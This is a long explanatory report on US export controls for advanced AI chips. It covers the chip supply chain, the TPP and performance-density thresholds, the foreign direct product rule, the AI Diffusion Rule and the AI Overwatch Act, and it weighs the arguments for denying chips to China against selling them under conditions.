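# Export controls on advanced AI chips and the partnerships that design and make them

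## How an AI chip is designed, made and sold, and how US law reaches it

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who may buy, make or use the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has the most extensive set. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued its first rule on such chips in October 2022, with China as the main target, and has revised the controls every year since. BIS justifies the controls on military grounds. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) argues that advanced AI models can help an adversary design weapons and plan operations, and that developing them requires the processing power of advanced chips.

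The newest US rules use "SI", for "super intelligence", where older ones use "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adopted the new term to follow an executive order. The new term covers the same chips.

These chips are hard to control largely because companies in several countries help make them. A firm in California may design the chip, a factory in Taiwan may make it with Dutch and American machines, a South Korean company may supply the memory, and the buyer may install the finished chip in Malaysia.

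### From design to data center

Nvidia's H100 is a useful example. The company launched this graphics processing unit (GPU) in 2022, and AI developers bought it in very large numbers. GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU performs many small multiplications in parallel (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

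Engineers at Nvidia describe the chip's logic in code. Design software then turns the code into a layout, a file with the position of every transistor and wire, and simulates the result before manufacturing begins. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, an American-based arm of a German group, together had about three quarters of the world market for this software in 2024. Designers also license ready-made design blocks. The best-known licensor is Arm, a British company, whose instruction set Nvidia uses in Grace, the general-purpose processor it pairs with its GPUs.

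Nvidia is by far the leading chip designer. Estimates of its share of AI processor sales in 2025 ranged from about 80 to 90 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that its American rivals, AMD and Intel, have narrowed the performance gap but have not much weakened its market position.

Some large buyers want their own chip but lack the staff to finish the design. They hire a design-service partner, which turns the customer's architecture into a layout that a factory can make, supplies circuit blocks such as the high-speed links between chips, and often books factory capacity. The US company Broadcom leads this business and is best known for its work on Google's tensor processing units. It competes with Marvell, also based in the United States, and with MediaTek and Alchip in Taiwan.

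The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The H100 is made by Taiwan's TSMC, which took about 70 percent of world foundry revenue in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Samsung, of South Korea, was second with about 7 percent. TSMC prints the layout onto a silicon wafer layer by layer and cuts the wafer into dies. An H100 die measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so Nvidia began joining multiple dies into one GPU with its Blackwell generation in 2024.

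TSMC buys its production machines from other companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects a chip's layers. TSMC's use of those American machines gives the US its strongest legal basis for controlling chips made in Taiwan.

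Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips sit beside the GPU die and are wired to it through a very wide connection. Nvidia has used HBM in its data center GPUs since 2016. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron supply nearly all of it. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix alone had about 60 percent of the market in mid-2025.

Packaging joins the die to its memory. TSMC packages the H100 itself, mounting the die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Outside companies do similar work for many other chips. US rules call them "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) companies, and the largest is ASE, of Taiwan. A packager can also combine several modest dies into one powerful product.

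Server makers then mount the finished GPUs, typically eight to a machine, and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese companies dominate this step too. Foxconn, the biggest, put its share of AI server production at about 40 percent in 2025. The servers go mostly to cloud companies, which install them by the thousand and rent out the computing time. Amazon led that market in 2025 with roughly 30 percent of world spending, ahead of Microsoft and Google.

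So an H100 can travel from wafer to data center without ever entering the United States. What leaves California is a file.

### Which chips the law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, a catalog of goods, software and technology in numbered entries. A seller finds the product's entry and checks whether the product needs a license for its destination. If it does, the seller applies to BIS, which can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS has published standing exceptions for some combinations of product and destination, which allow the seller to ship without applying.

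AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Its paragraph .a covers the most powerful processors, .b a weaker tier, and .c high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the .a and .b paragraphs in October 2023, replacing earlier, more complicated criteria. The same rule added matching paragraphs to nine other entries for products that contain such chips, so an H100 remains controlled after a server maker builds it into a machine.

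Two quantities decide whether a processor falls under .a or .b. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from February of that year, reprints the whole entry with both formulas:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

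Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step of multiplying matrices. Data sheets by convention count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

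The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length puts the two rates on the same scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

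Only a chip's ordinary, "dense" speed counts toward TPP, but manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high. Since 2020, Nvidia's data center chips have been able to skip zeros in sparse matrices, which doubles their nominal speed if at least two of every four neighboring values are zero.

The area in the second formula includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that foundries use in their advanced processes. Otherwise a designer could lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors to the package.

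These are the limits for data center chips, rearranged from the regulation so that each combination appears once:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

All other chips are outside both paragraphs. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, are also outside them if their TPP is under 4,800. The limits appear unchanged since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists no new threshold among the changes from November 2026.

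The density test exists because buyers can combine chips. Without it, a company could split one forbidden processor into several small, efficient ones, each below the 4,800 threshold, and connect them in the data center.

### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia has redesigned its products around these limits twice. The October 2022 rule combined a performance limit with a 600-gigabyte-per-second limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best GPUs that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but kept their computing speed for AI. BIS concluded that some chips the 2022 rule didn't cover were nearly as good for training AI models as those it did. In October 2023 it dropped the limit on data exchange speed and added a test of performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new rule.

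| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense speed at 8 bits, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP (speed × 8) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area, square millimeters | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Entry | 3A090.a | none |

The H100 figures are for the version that plugs into Nvidia's own server boards, and the H20 figures are the ones that circulated when Nvidia introduced the chip to Chinese customers. The H100 has more than three times the TPP that puts a chip in 3A090.a, and its density does not even come into it. (With the advertised sparse speed of 3,958 its TPP would come out at 31,664, twice the correct value.)

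The H20 is much closer to the limits. Its TPP is 32 points under 2,400, a margin of 1.3 percent. Above 2,400, any density from 1.6 up would have put the chip in 3A090.b. Below 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.9. Its density is that low because it uses the H100's large die with much of the circuitry switched off, and the idle silicon still counts as area. The same computing power on a die of 740 square millimeters or less would have needed a license. A single die cannot offer much more computing power than the H20 and stay outside the controls, because a chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of advanced silicon, nearly twice the area of an H100 die.

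Neither formula includes memory. The H20 carries 96 gigabytes of HBM and moves about 4 terabytes per second between memory and processor, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. The H20 is far weaker for training, but it is a good chip for running a finished model, where the processor often waits for data from memory. This omission has probably come to matter more over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the speed of Nvidia's leading GPUs at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took well over three years to double.

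The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) brought HBM under control in December 2024. Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its footprint, a threshold that the H100's type of stack exceeds several times over. But the paragraph excludes HBM in the same package as a processor, where processing is the main function. A loose stack therefore needed a license for China at a time when an H20 with six such stacks did not.

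BIS closed the gap for the H20 in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter to apply for a license for that chip and any other with similar memory or link bandwidth. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without changing the published thresholds. Memory bandwidth entered the published rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips eligible for case-by-case review only if their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and their TPP is below 21,000. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing power and faster memory, meets both conditions.

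The effect of such a change depends on the best chip a Chinese buyer can otherwise get. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold, and estimate that the new policy could shrink it to 3.54-fold. The first figure is about 6.7 times the second, which is also the ratio of an H200's TPP to an H20's. If the limit stays fixed, the gap widens as the leading chips get faster.

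### How a chip from Taiwan comes under US law

A country's export law ordinarily covers what leaves its territory. To control an H100 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Shanghai, the United States relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods that foreigners make with American technology, software or tools. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS had built a version of the rule around one Chinese company, Huawei, before the AI controls, and in 2022 it reused that model against Chinese organizations it linked to advanced computing.

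The version for AI chips has a product test and a destination test, and a chip must meet both. In the regulations as they stood in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security offers two ways to meet the product test:

- The chip is the "direct product" of American technology or software that appears in certain entries of the control list. An H100 qualifies through Nvidia's design and the software behind it.
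- The chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology, or in which a "major component" is. A major component means a piece of equipment essential to production, so one American etching machine on the production line can be enough.

In both cases the chip must also fall under 3A090 or one of the related entries. An ordinary phone chip from the same production line does not meet this test.

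The second route is more powerful because it covers chips designed without American help. A company in Beijing could design an AI processor with no American engineers, software or licensed blocks, and the chip would still fall under US law once TSMC had made it. BIS holds that producing advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools, so in its view US law reaches every leading-edge foundry. The whole system depends on that claim, which would weaken if a factory could make competitive chips using only non-American machines.

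The destination test has become almost a formality. In 2022 it covered chips on their way to China. According to the law firm Covington, BIS widened it in January 2025 to every destination in the world. The November 2026 rule scrapped much else from that month but kept this worldwide scope, a decision Morrison Foerster call a major development. The rule depends on the seller's "knowledge" of where the chip is going, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so it can still apply to a seller who avoids asking.

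US law covers a chip everywhere, but whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip's destination. Since November 2026, the most powerful chips have needed a license to go to three groups of countries, which BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5. Countries are in D:1 for national security reasons, in D:4 because of missile technology, and in D:5 because of a US arms embargo. D:5 had 23 members in early 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau like a member. BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk of diversion there, which is the movement of a chip to a buyer, place or use that its export did not permit.

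If H100s made by TSMC go to a German company's data center in Frankfurt, US law applies to them, but the seller normally needs no license. The seller would need one to supply a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur, but not an American cloud company there, as long as the seller files certain reports. Sales to Shanghai always require a license, and BIS starts by presuming it will refuse, except for the chips it has reviewed case by case since January 2026.

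### Rules that follow the buyer

Destination is a crude test, because a company can take delivery almost anywhere. BIS has two tools that attach to the buyer instead.

The older one is the Entity List, a public list of companies, institutes and people to whom nobody may ship specified items without a license. For many of them, the license requirement covers everything subject to the US regulations, including ordinary electronics. Some names also carry a footnote that extends the restriction to foreign-made goods. In October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave "footnote 4" to 28 Chinese organizations. According to BIS's summary of the foreign direct product rules, this footnote restricts any item made abroad with certain American technology, whether or not the item is on the control list. A foundry therefore needs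 a license to sell such a customer even a chip far below the 3A090 limits. BIS placed another 13 Chinese organizations under footnote 4 in October 2023. In December 2024, it added a "footnote 5" aimed at the production of advanced chips inside China.

A control based on a list of names can miss companies it doesn't name. BIS reports that Chinese companies persistently try to get around the Entity List through intermediaries and shell companies, and a new subsidiary in a third country is not on any list.

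The second tool is therefore a control based on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 17, 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company takes delivery. The rule treats a Beijing company's data center in Frankfurt much like one in Beijing. The seller has to find out who owns the customer, which can be hard when there are several layers of holding companies.

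Until November 2026, this control concerned the party that received the chips. It did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing time on someone else's chips, the gap the newest rule addresses.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to replace this patchwork with a single worldwide system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. In the rule's introduction, BIS describes the aim as regulating the global diffusion of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The rule required a license to export the most powerful chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers, which Covington described in detail.

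The first tier held the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Companies from those places could buy chips for use there with few restrictions. The third tier held China, the rest of D:5 and Macau, where the existing near-ban continued. All other countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, were in the second tier and faced a quota. BIS would presumptively approve licenses for each such country until its chips reached a combined TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that. The quota equals about 50,000 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota doubled. Orders up to a TPP of 26.9 million per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no license. Large cloud companies could earn a separate status that let them build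 outside the quotas. The rule also placed the first export controls on the weights of certain unpublished AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. That month, amid protests from the industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was quicker for BIS than repealing it, but left the text on the books. The rule had absorbed the 2023 control on buyers with Chinese headquarters into its own worldwide license requirement, so once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the 2023 control still applied. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31,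 confirmed that the 2023 control had applied all along. It added that bona fide data center operators did not, for the time being, have to stop using chips they already had. BIS did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when a new rule removed the tiers, the quotas and the control on model weights.

### The US rules in order

- **October 2022:** BIS introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China, together with the foreign direct product rule that extends them to chips from foreign factories.
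- **October 2023:** BIS replaced the original chip criteria with today's TPP and performance density limits, extended the license requirement to the D:1 and D:4 countries, and added the control that follows a buyer's headquarters.
- **December 2024:** BIS put high-bandwidth memory under control and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule and, days later, the foundry due diligence rule, under which foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled.
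- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to China and Macau.
- **November 2026:** BIS made a license necessary for chips in data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, added five countries to the license requirement, tightened the foundry due diligence rule and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

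## The case for denying China advanced chips

Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider selling China the H200 and weaker chips. Supporters of denial want to sell China less than that, or at least nothing better. They include legislators of both parties, former national security officials and the heads of some AI companies. Their argument has five steps:

1. Computing power limits what AI developers can do. (Empirical.)
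2. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips. (Empirical.)
3. Denying China those chips therefore preserves an American lead in AI. (Empirical, but a forecast that depends on how fast China's own chipmakers improve.)
4. The lead matters for military power, cyber operations and the safety of AI. (Partly a forecast, partly a judgment about who should hold such power.)
5. The lead lasts only if the United States closes the ways around the controls. (Empirical, since it depends on how much computing power gets through each one.)

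### Computing power and who supplies it

Developers train the leading models on very large clusters. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs as plausible sizes. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, defended the controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model close to the best American ones at a low reported training cost, and many observers concluded that chips mattered less than supporters of the controls had assumed. Amodei replied that AI companies spend such savings on training stronger models, and he expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers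 and so has a commercial interest in the controls. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had no such interest when he told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

Better algorithms shorten a lead, at least when it is measured in time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose American developers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese developers and both use the same algorithms. At a factor of 3, the Chinese developers reach today's American level in about 25 months. At a factor of 60, they need about seven months. The Americans still have ten times the computing power then, so they stay ahead, but crossing a threshold first protects them for much less time when algorithms improve quickly.

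The few companies that make advanced chips, their memory and the lithography machines are mostly in Asia and Europe, so American control depends on the foreign direct product rule and on allied governments. China makes its own AI chips, but Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power that year as Nvidia.

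### What denial preserves

While chips are scarce, selling them to China can also leave fewer for American buyers. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that US firms shouldn't have to wait behind customers in hostile countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, made a similar point to Senate leaders in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

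Suppose American companies hold 90 units of computing power and Chinese companies hold 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If Nvidia sold China 10 units that would otherwise have gone to Americans, the ratio would drop to 4 to 1. If Nvidia could make those 10 units in addition to its American orders, the ratio would still drop to 4.5 to 1. Scarcity makes the drop somewhat larger, but most of it comes from China's gain, so more factory capacity would not make the sales harmless for someone who cares about the relative lead.

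### Why the lead would matter

BIS bases its controls on the military uses of AI. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, goes further in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describing a race with the Chinese Communist Party whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority."

Supporters of denial also doubt that a seller can keep chips in civilian hands. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology companies are supposed to help the armed forces. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) and objects that Nvidia wants to sell them millions of advanced chips. Both companies deny that they work for the military.

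The military argument is weaker for models that already exist. As Barnett points out, a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on a few. A Chinese military unit could therefore run a downloaded or stolen model on a handful of smuggled servers, whatever the export rules. Denial can still delay the training of better Chinese models and limit use at scale. For example, a cyber operation that runs thousands of copies of a model at once to search for flaws in other countries' software needs many chips.

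A less familiar argument concerns safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. Without a lead, a developer that pauses to fix a dangerous model risks being overtaken by one that doesn't. But the chip rules don't require American developers to use the time for safety, and even with a lead over China, those developers would still be racing one another.

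### Closing the gaps

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can get computing power in other ways. It can buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, though the 2023 control on buyers with Chinese headquarters addresses this. It can order its own design from a foundry through a front company, which is why BIS wrote the foundry due diligence rule. It can also rent computing time abroad or buy from smugglers.

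Renting became the main concern in 2026. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said that adversaries must not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy", as quoted in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). BIS gave much the same reason for its November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. (Unusually, the press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.)

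Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The controls can work even if the government leaves some gaps open, though some supporters conclude otherwise. Smugglers have to buy, hide and move each server, so smuggling can leave China with far fewer chips than open sales would. Rented computing isn't limited in this way, because one contract can cover a whole data center. The size of each gap matters more than the number of gaps, although closing one will push some buyers toward the others.

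### Keeping an agreement possible

There is a separate argument for chip controls that doesn't depend on beating China. Governments may one day decide that AI has become too dangerous to develop further, and Barnett asks whether they would still be able to stop. In the agreement that Barnett has in mind, states would:

- ban training runs above a set amount of computing power
- move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers
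- track new chips from the factory
- restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade
- let other countries verify all of this

The plan works only if governments know where the chips are. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centers. Smuggled chips are especially worrying because they leave no formal records, and enough untracked hardware in countries that refuse to cooperate could make the plan infeasible. Barnett thinks widespread proliferation may be irreversible and recommends acting early, because the point of no return may pass unnoticed.

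This is a good argument for keeping chips concentrated and on record, but a less certain one for denying them to China. Inspectors could find a legally sold chip in a known Chinese data center more easily than a smuggled one. Barnett also warns that tracking would become much harder if chip production spread to more places, which denial may encourage. On the other hand, chips already in China would be a serious problem if China refused to join an agreement. The case for denial therefore depends largely on whether one expects Beijing to sign and admit inspectors. Banks, who wants to win the race, and Barnett, who wants governments to be able to call it off, could easily disagree about what to do next even if they supported the same controls today.

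### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can loosen its chip rules without asking Congress, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in the House in December 2025, would reduce that discretion. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with two more senators from each party.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data center chips into two classes. "Covered" chips would need an individual license and advance notice to Congress. They include everything above the 3A090 limits, and also chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second or with fast links to other chips. "Restricted" chips are a subset for which BIS would have to refuse every license. A chip is restricted if it meets one of these tests:

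- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more
- a first sale offer after January 1, 2026, and a performance above the ordinary 3A090 limits

These are the results for four chips:

| Chip | TPP | Treatment in the April bill |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Covered, because of its memory bandwidth |
| H200 | 15,832 | Covered |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | Restricted |
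| A new chip as fast as the H200 | 15,832 | Restricted, because of its date |

The H200, with a density of about 19.4, falls just outside the ban. The date test would stop Nvidia from designing another H800 or H20 to fit just under the limits. At best, China could buy chips that were already on the market in 2025.

The bill applies to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to other D:5 countries that the Secretary of State designates. Like the 2023 control, it also covers buyers located elsewhere if they are headquartered in one of these countries.

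BIS would have to send two congressional committees any proposed license for a covered chip at least 30 days before approving it, with the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It would also have to certify that the buyer won't support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale won't reduce supply for Americans. A third certification, that the sale won't hurt the US lead in installed computing power, would make the argument from relative advantage part of the law.

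The April bill would also have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until the Commerce Department delivered an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", for which the bill set no deadline. In the strategy, the department would have had to determine whether China would make fewer of its own chips if it could buy American ones, a question that opponents of denial often raise.

The House and Senate bills at first gave Congress different roles. The Senate's April text required notice and certification but created no special procedure for stopping a sale. Mast's version let Congress block a license within 30 days by a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI Overwatch Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. FDD Action compares this to the review of arms sales that Congress has conducted since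 1976. But a president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale with one, so in practice the review would probably work through delay and publicity.

### The chip measures in the defense bill

Supporters attached the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They had tried this before with Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators left it out of the final bill, as Faisal recounts.

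In July 2026, Senate leaders put the AI Overwatch Act into their version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. They also added the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, which covers allied sales of chipmaking equipment. According to an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks (2026), all three face significant opposition in the technology industry, and the Senate version cut the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. The April text had no end date. The House passed its own defense bill the same month, 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

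Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for the three measures on December 3. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released the negotiated text on December 8 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes all three measures. McGuire told them that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. BIS already has a remote access rule, but it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on its own, and a statute would keep it from doing the same with this requirement. Faisal describes a 30-day window in which Congress could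 block a license for other advanced chips.

As of December 9, 2026, the bill was not yet law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it was due before the House Rules Committee that day, and that Bloomberg expected final votes in both chambers within days. It would then need the president's signature.

The ban would change little at first. BIS does not license Blackwell sales to China now, and Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200s it had licenses to sell. If the president signs the ban in December and the 18 months start then, it would end in mid-2028, while the Trump administration is still in office to decide what comes next.

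## The case for selling chips to China under conditions

Supporters of conditional sales would also keep Nvidia's newest chips from China. They want to sell older ones, in limited numbers, to civilian buyers that BIS has vetted. The Trump administration adopted a version of this policy in 2025. Nvidia has at times wanted to go further and sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies, has long argued for access to the Chinese market. They make four claims:

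1. Sales keep Chinese developers on American chips and software. (Empirical.)
2. Lost sales become income for Chinese rivals and leave American companies less to spend on research. (Empirical.)
3. Chips a generation or more old give little away. (How much computing power they add is empirical. How much counts as "little" is a judgment.)
4. Rules that the United States imposes alone push buyers and partners toward other suppliers. (Empirical, but mostly a forecast.)

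Someone who accepts all four still has to judge whether a larger American market share is worth some help to Chinese AI.

### Software and market share

Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, which they rate ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents in efficiency, adoption and outside support. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retune its code. If it stays with Nvidia, Huawei's software attracts fewer users and improves more slowly.

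Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

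The claim is plausible as long as buyers trust the supply. But a Chinese company that has seen Washington block sales of a chip without warning has good reason to prepare for that to happen again, even while it buys all the Nvidia chips it can get.

### Sales and research budgets

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China and Hong Kong, 13 percent of its revenue. It spent about $13 billion on research and development worldwide. Losing a market of that size could hurt a chip designer, because developing a new chip costs about the same however many the company sells. Nvidia has not been visibly hurt so far. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

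The other half of the claim is that selling Nvidia chips to China takes business from Chinese rivals. When Alibaba orders from Huawei instead of Nvidia, the money helps pay for Huawei's next design, and Alibaba's engineers find faults in Huawei's software. Huawei gains these benefits only if it can fill the order. Its capacity was only about a twentieth of Nvidia's in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the share will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. A company that already sells every chip it can make loses few orders to Nvidia, although it can charge more when Nvidia is kept out. The claim will become stronger if Chinese factories catch up.

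### What an older chip gives away

Nvidia's H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only slightly more powerful than the Ascend 910C, which they call Huawei's best AI chip. If single chips are compared, then, the United States gives up little of its advantage by selling the H200.

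A buyer can install more of the weaker chips, so quantity changes the comparison. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The licenses BIS approved the following winter and spring covered more than four times as many chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore warn that H200s could help China build and run large, cutting-edge models. They also report that Nvidia's top chip of 2025 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200.

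At a House hearing in January 2026, expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could greatly help China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Mast said China would probably pull ahead if Nvidia could sell there without restrictions. Supporters of conditional sales can answer that nobody has proposed unrestricted sales. That makes the limit on quantity at least as important as the limit on performance.

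### Acting alone

In July 2023, the SIA warned that broad and sometimes unilateral restrictions could weaken American chip companies and invite Chinese retaliation, and it asked the government to coordinate with allies. The concern is that foreign companies can escape the foreign direct product rule by removing American technology from their products, and that foreign buyers may prefer suppliers whose governments are less likely to interfere. For AI chips, this is still mainly a future risk because Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 production to stay in China, leaving few Chinese chips for buyers elsewhere.

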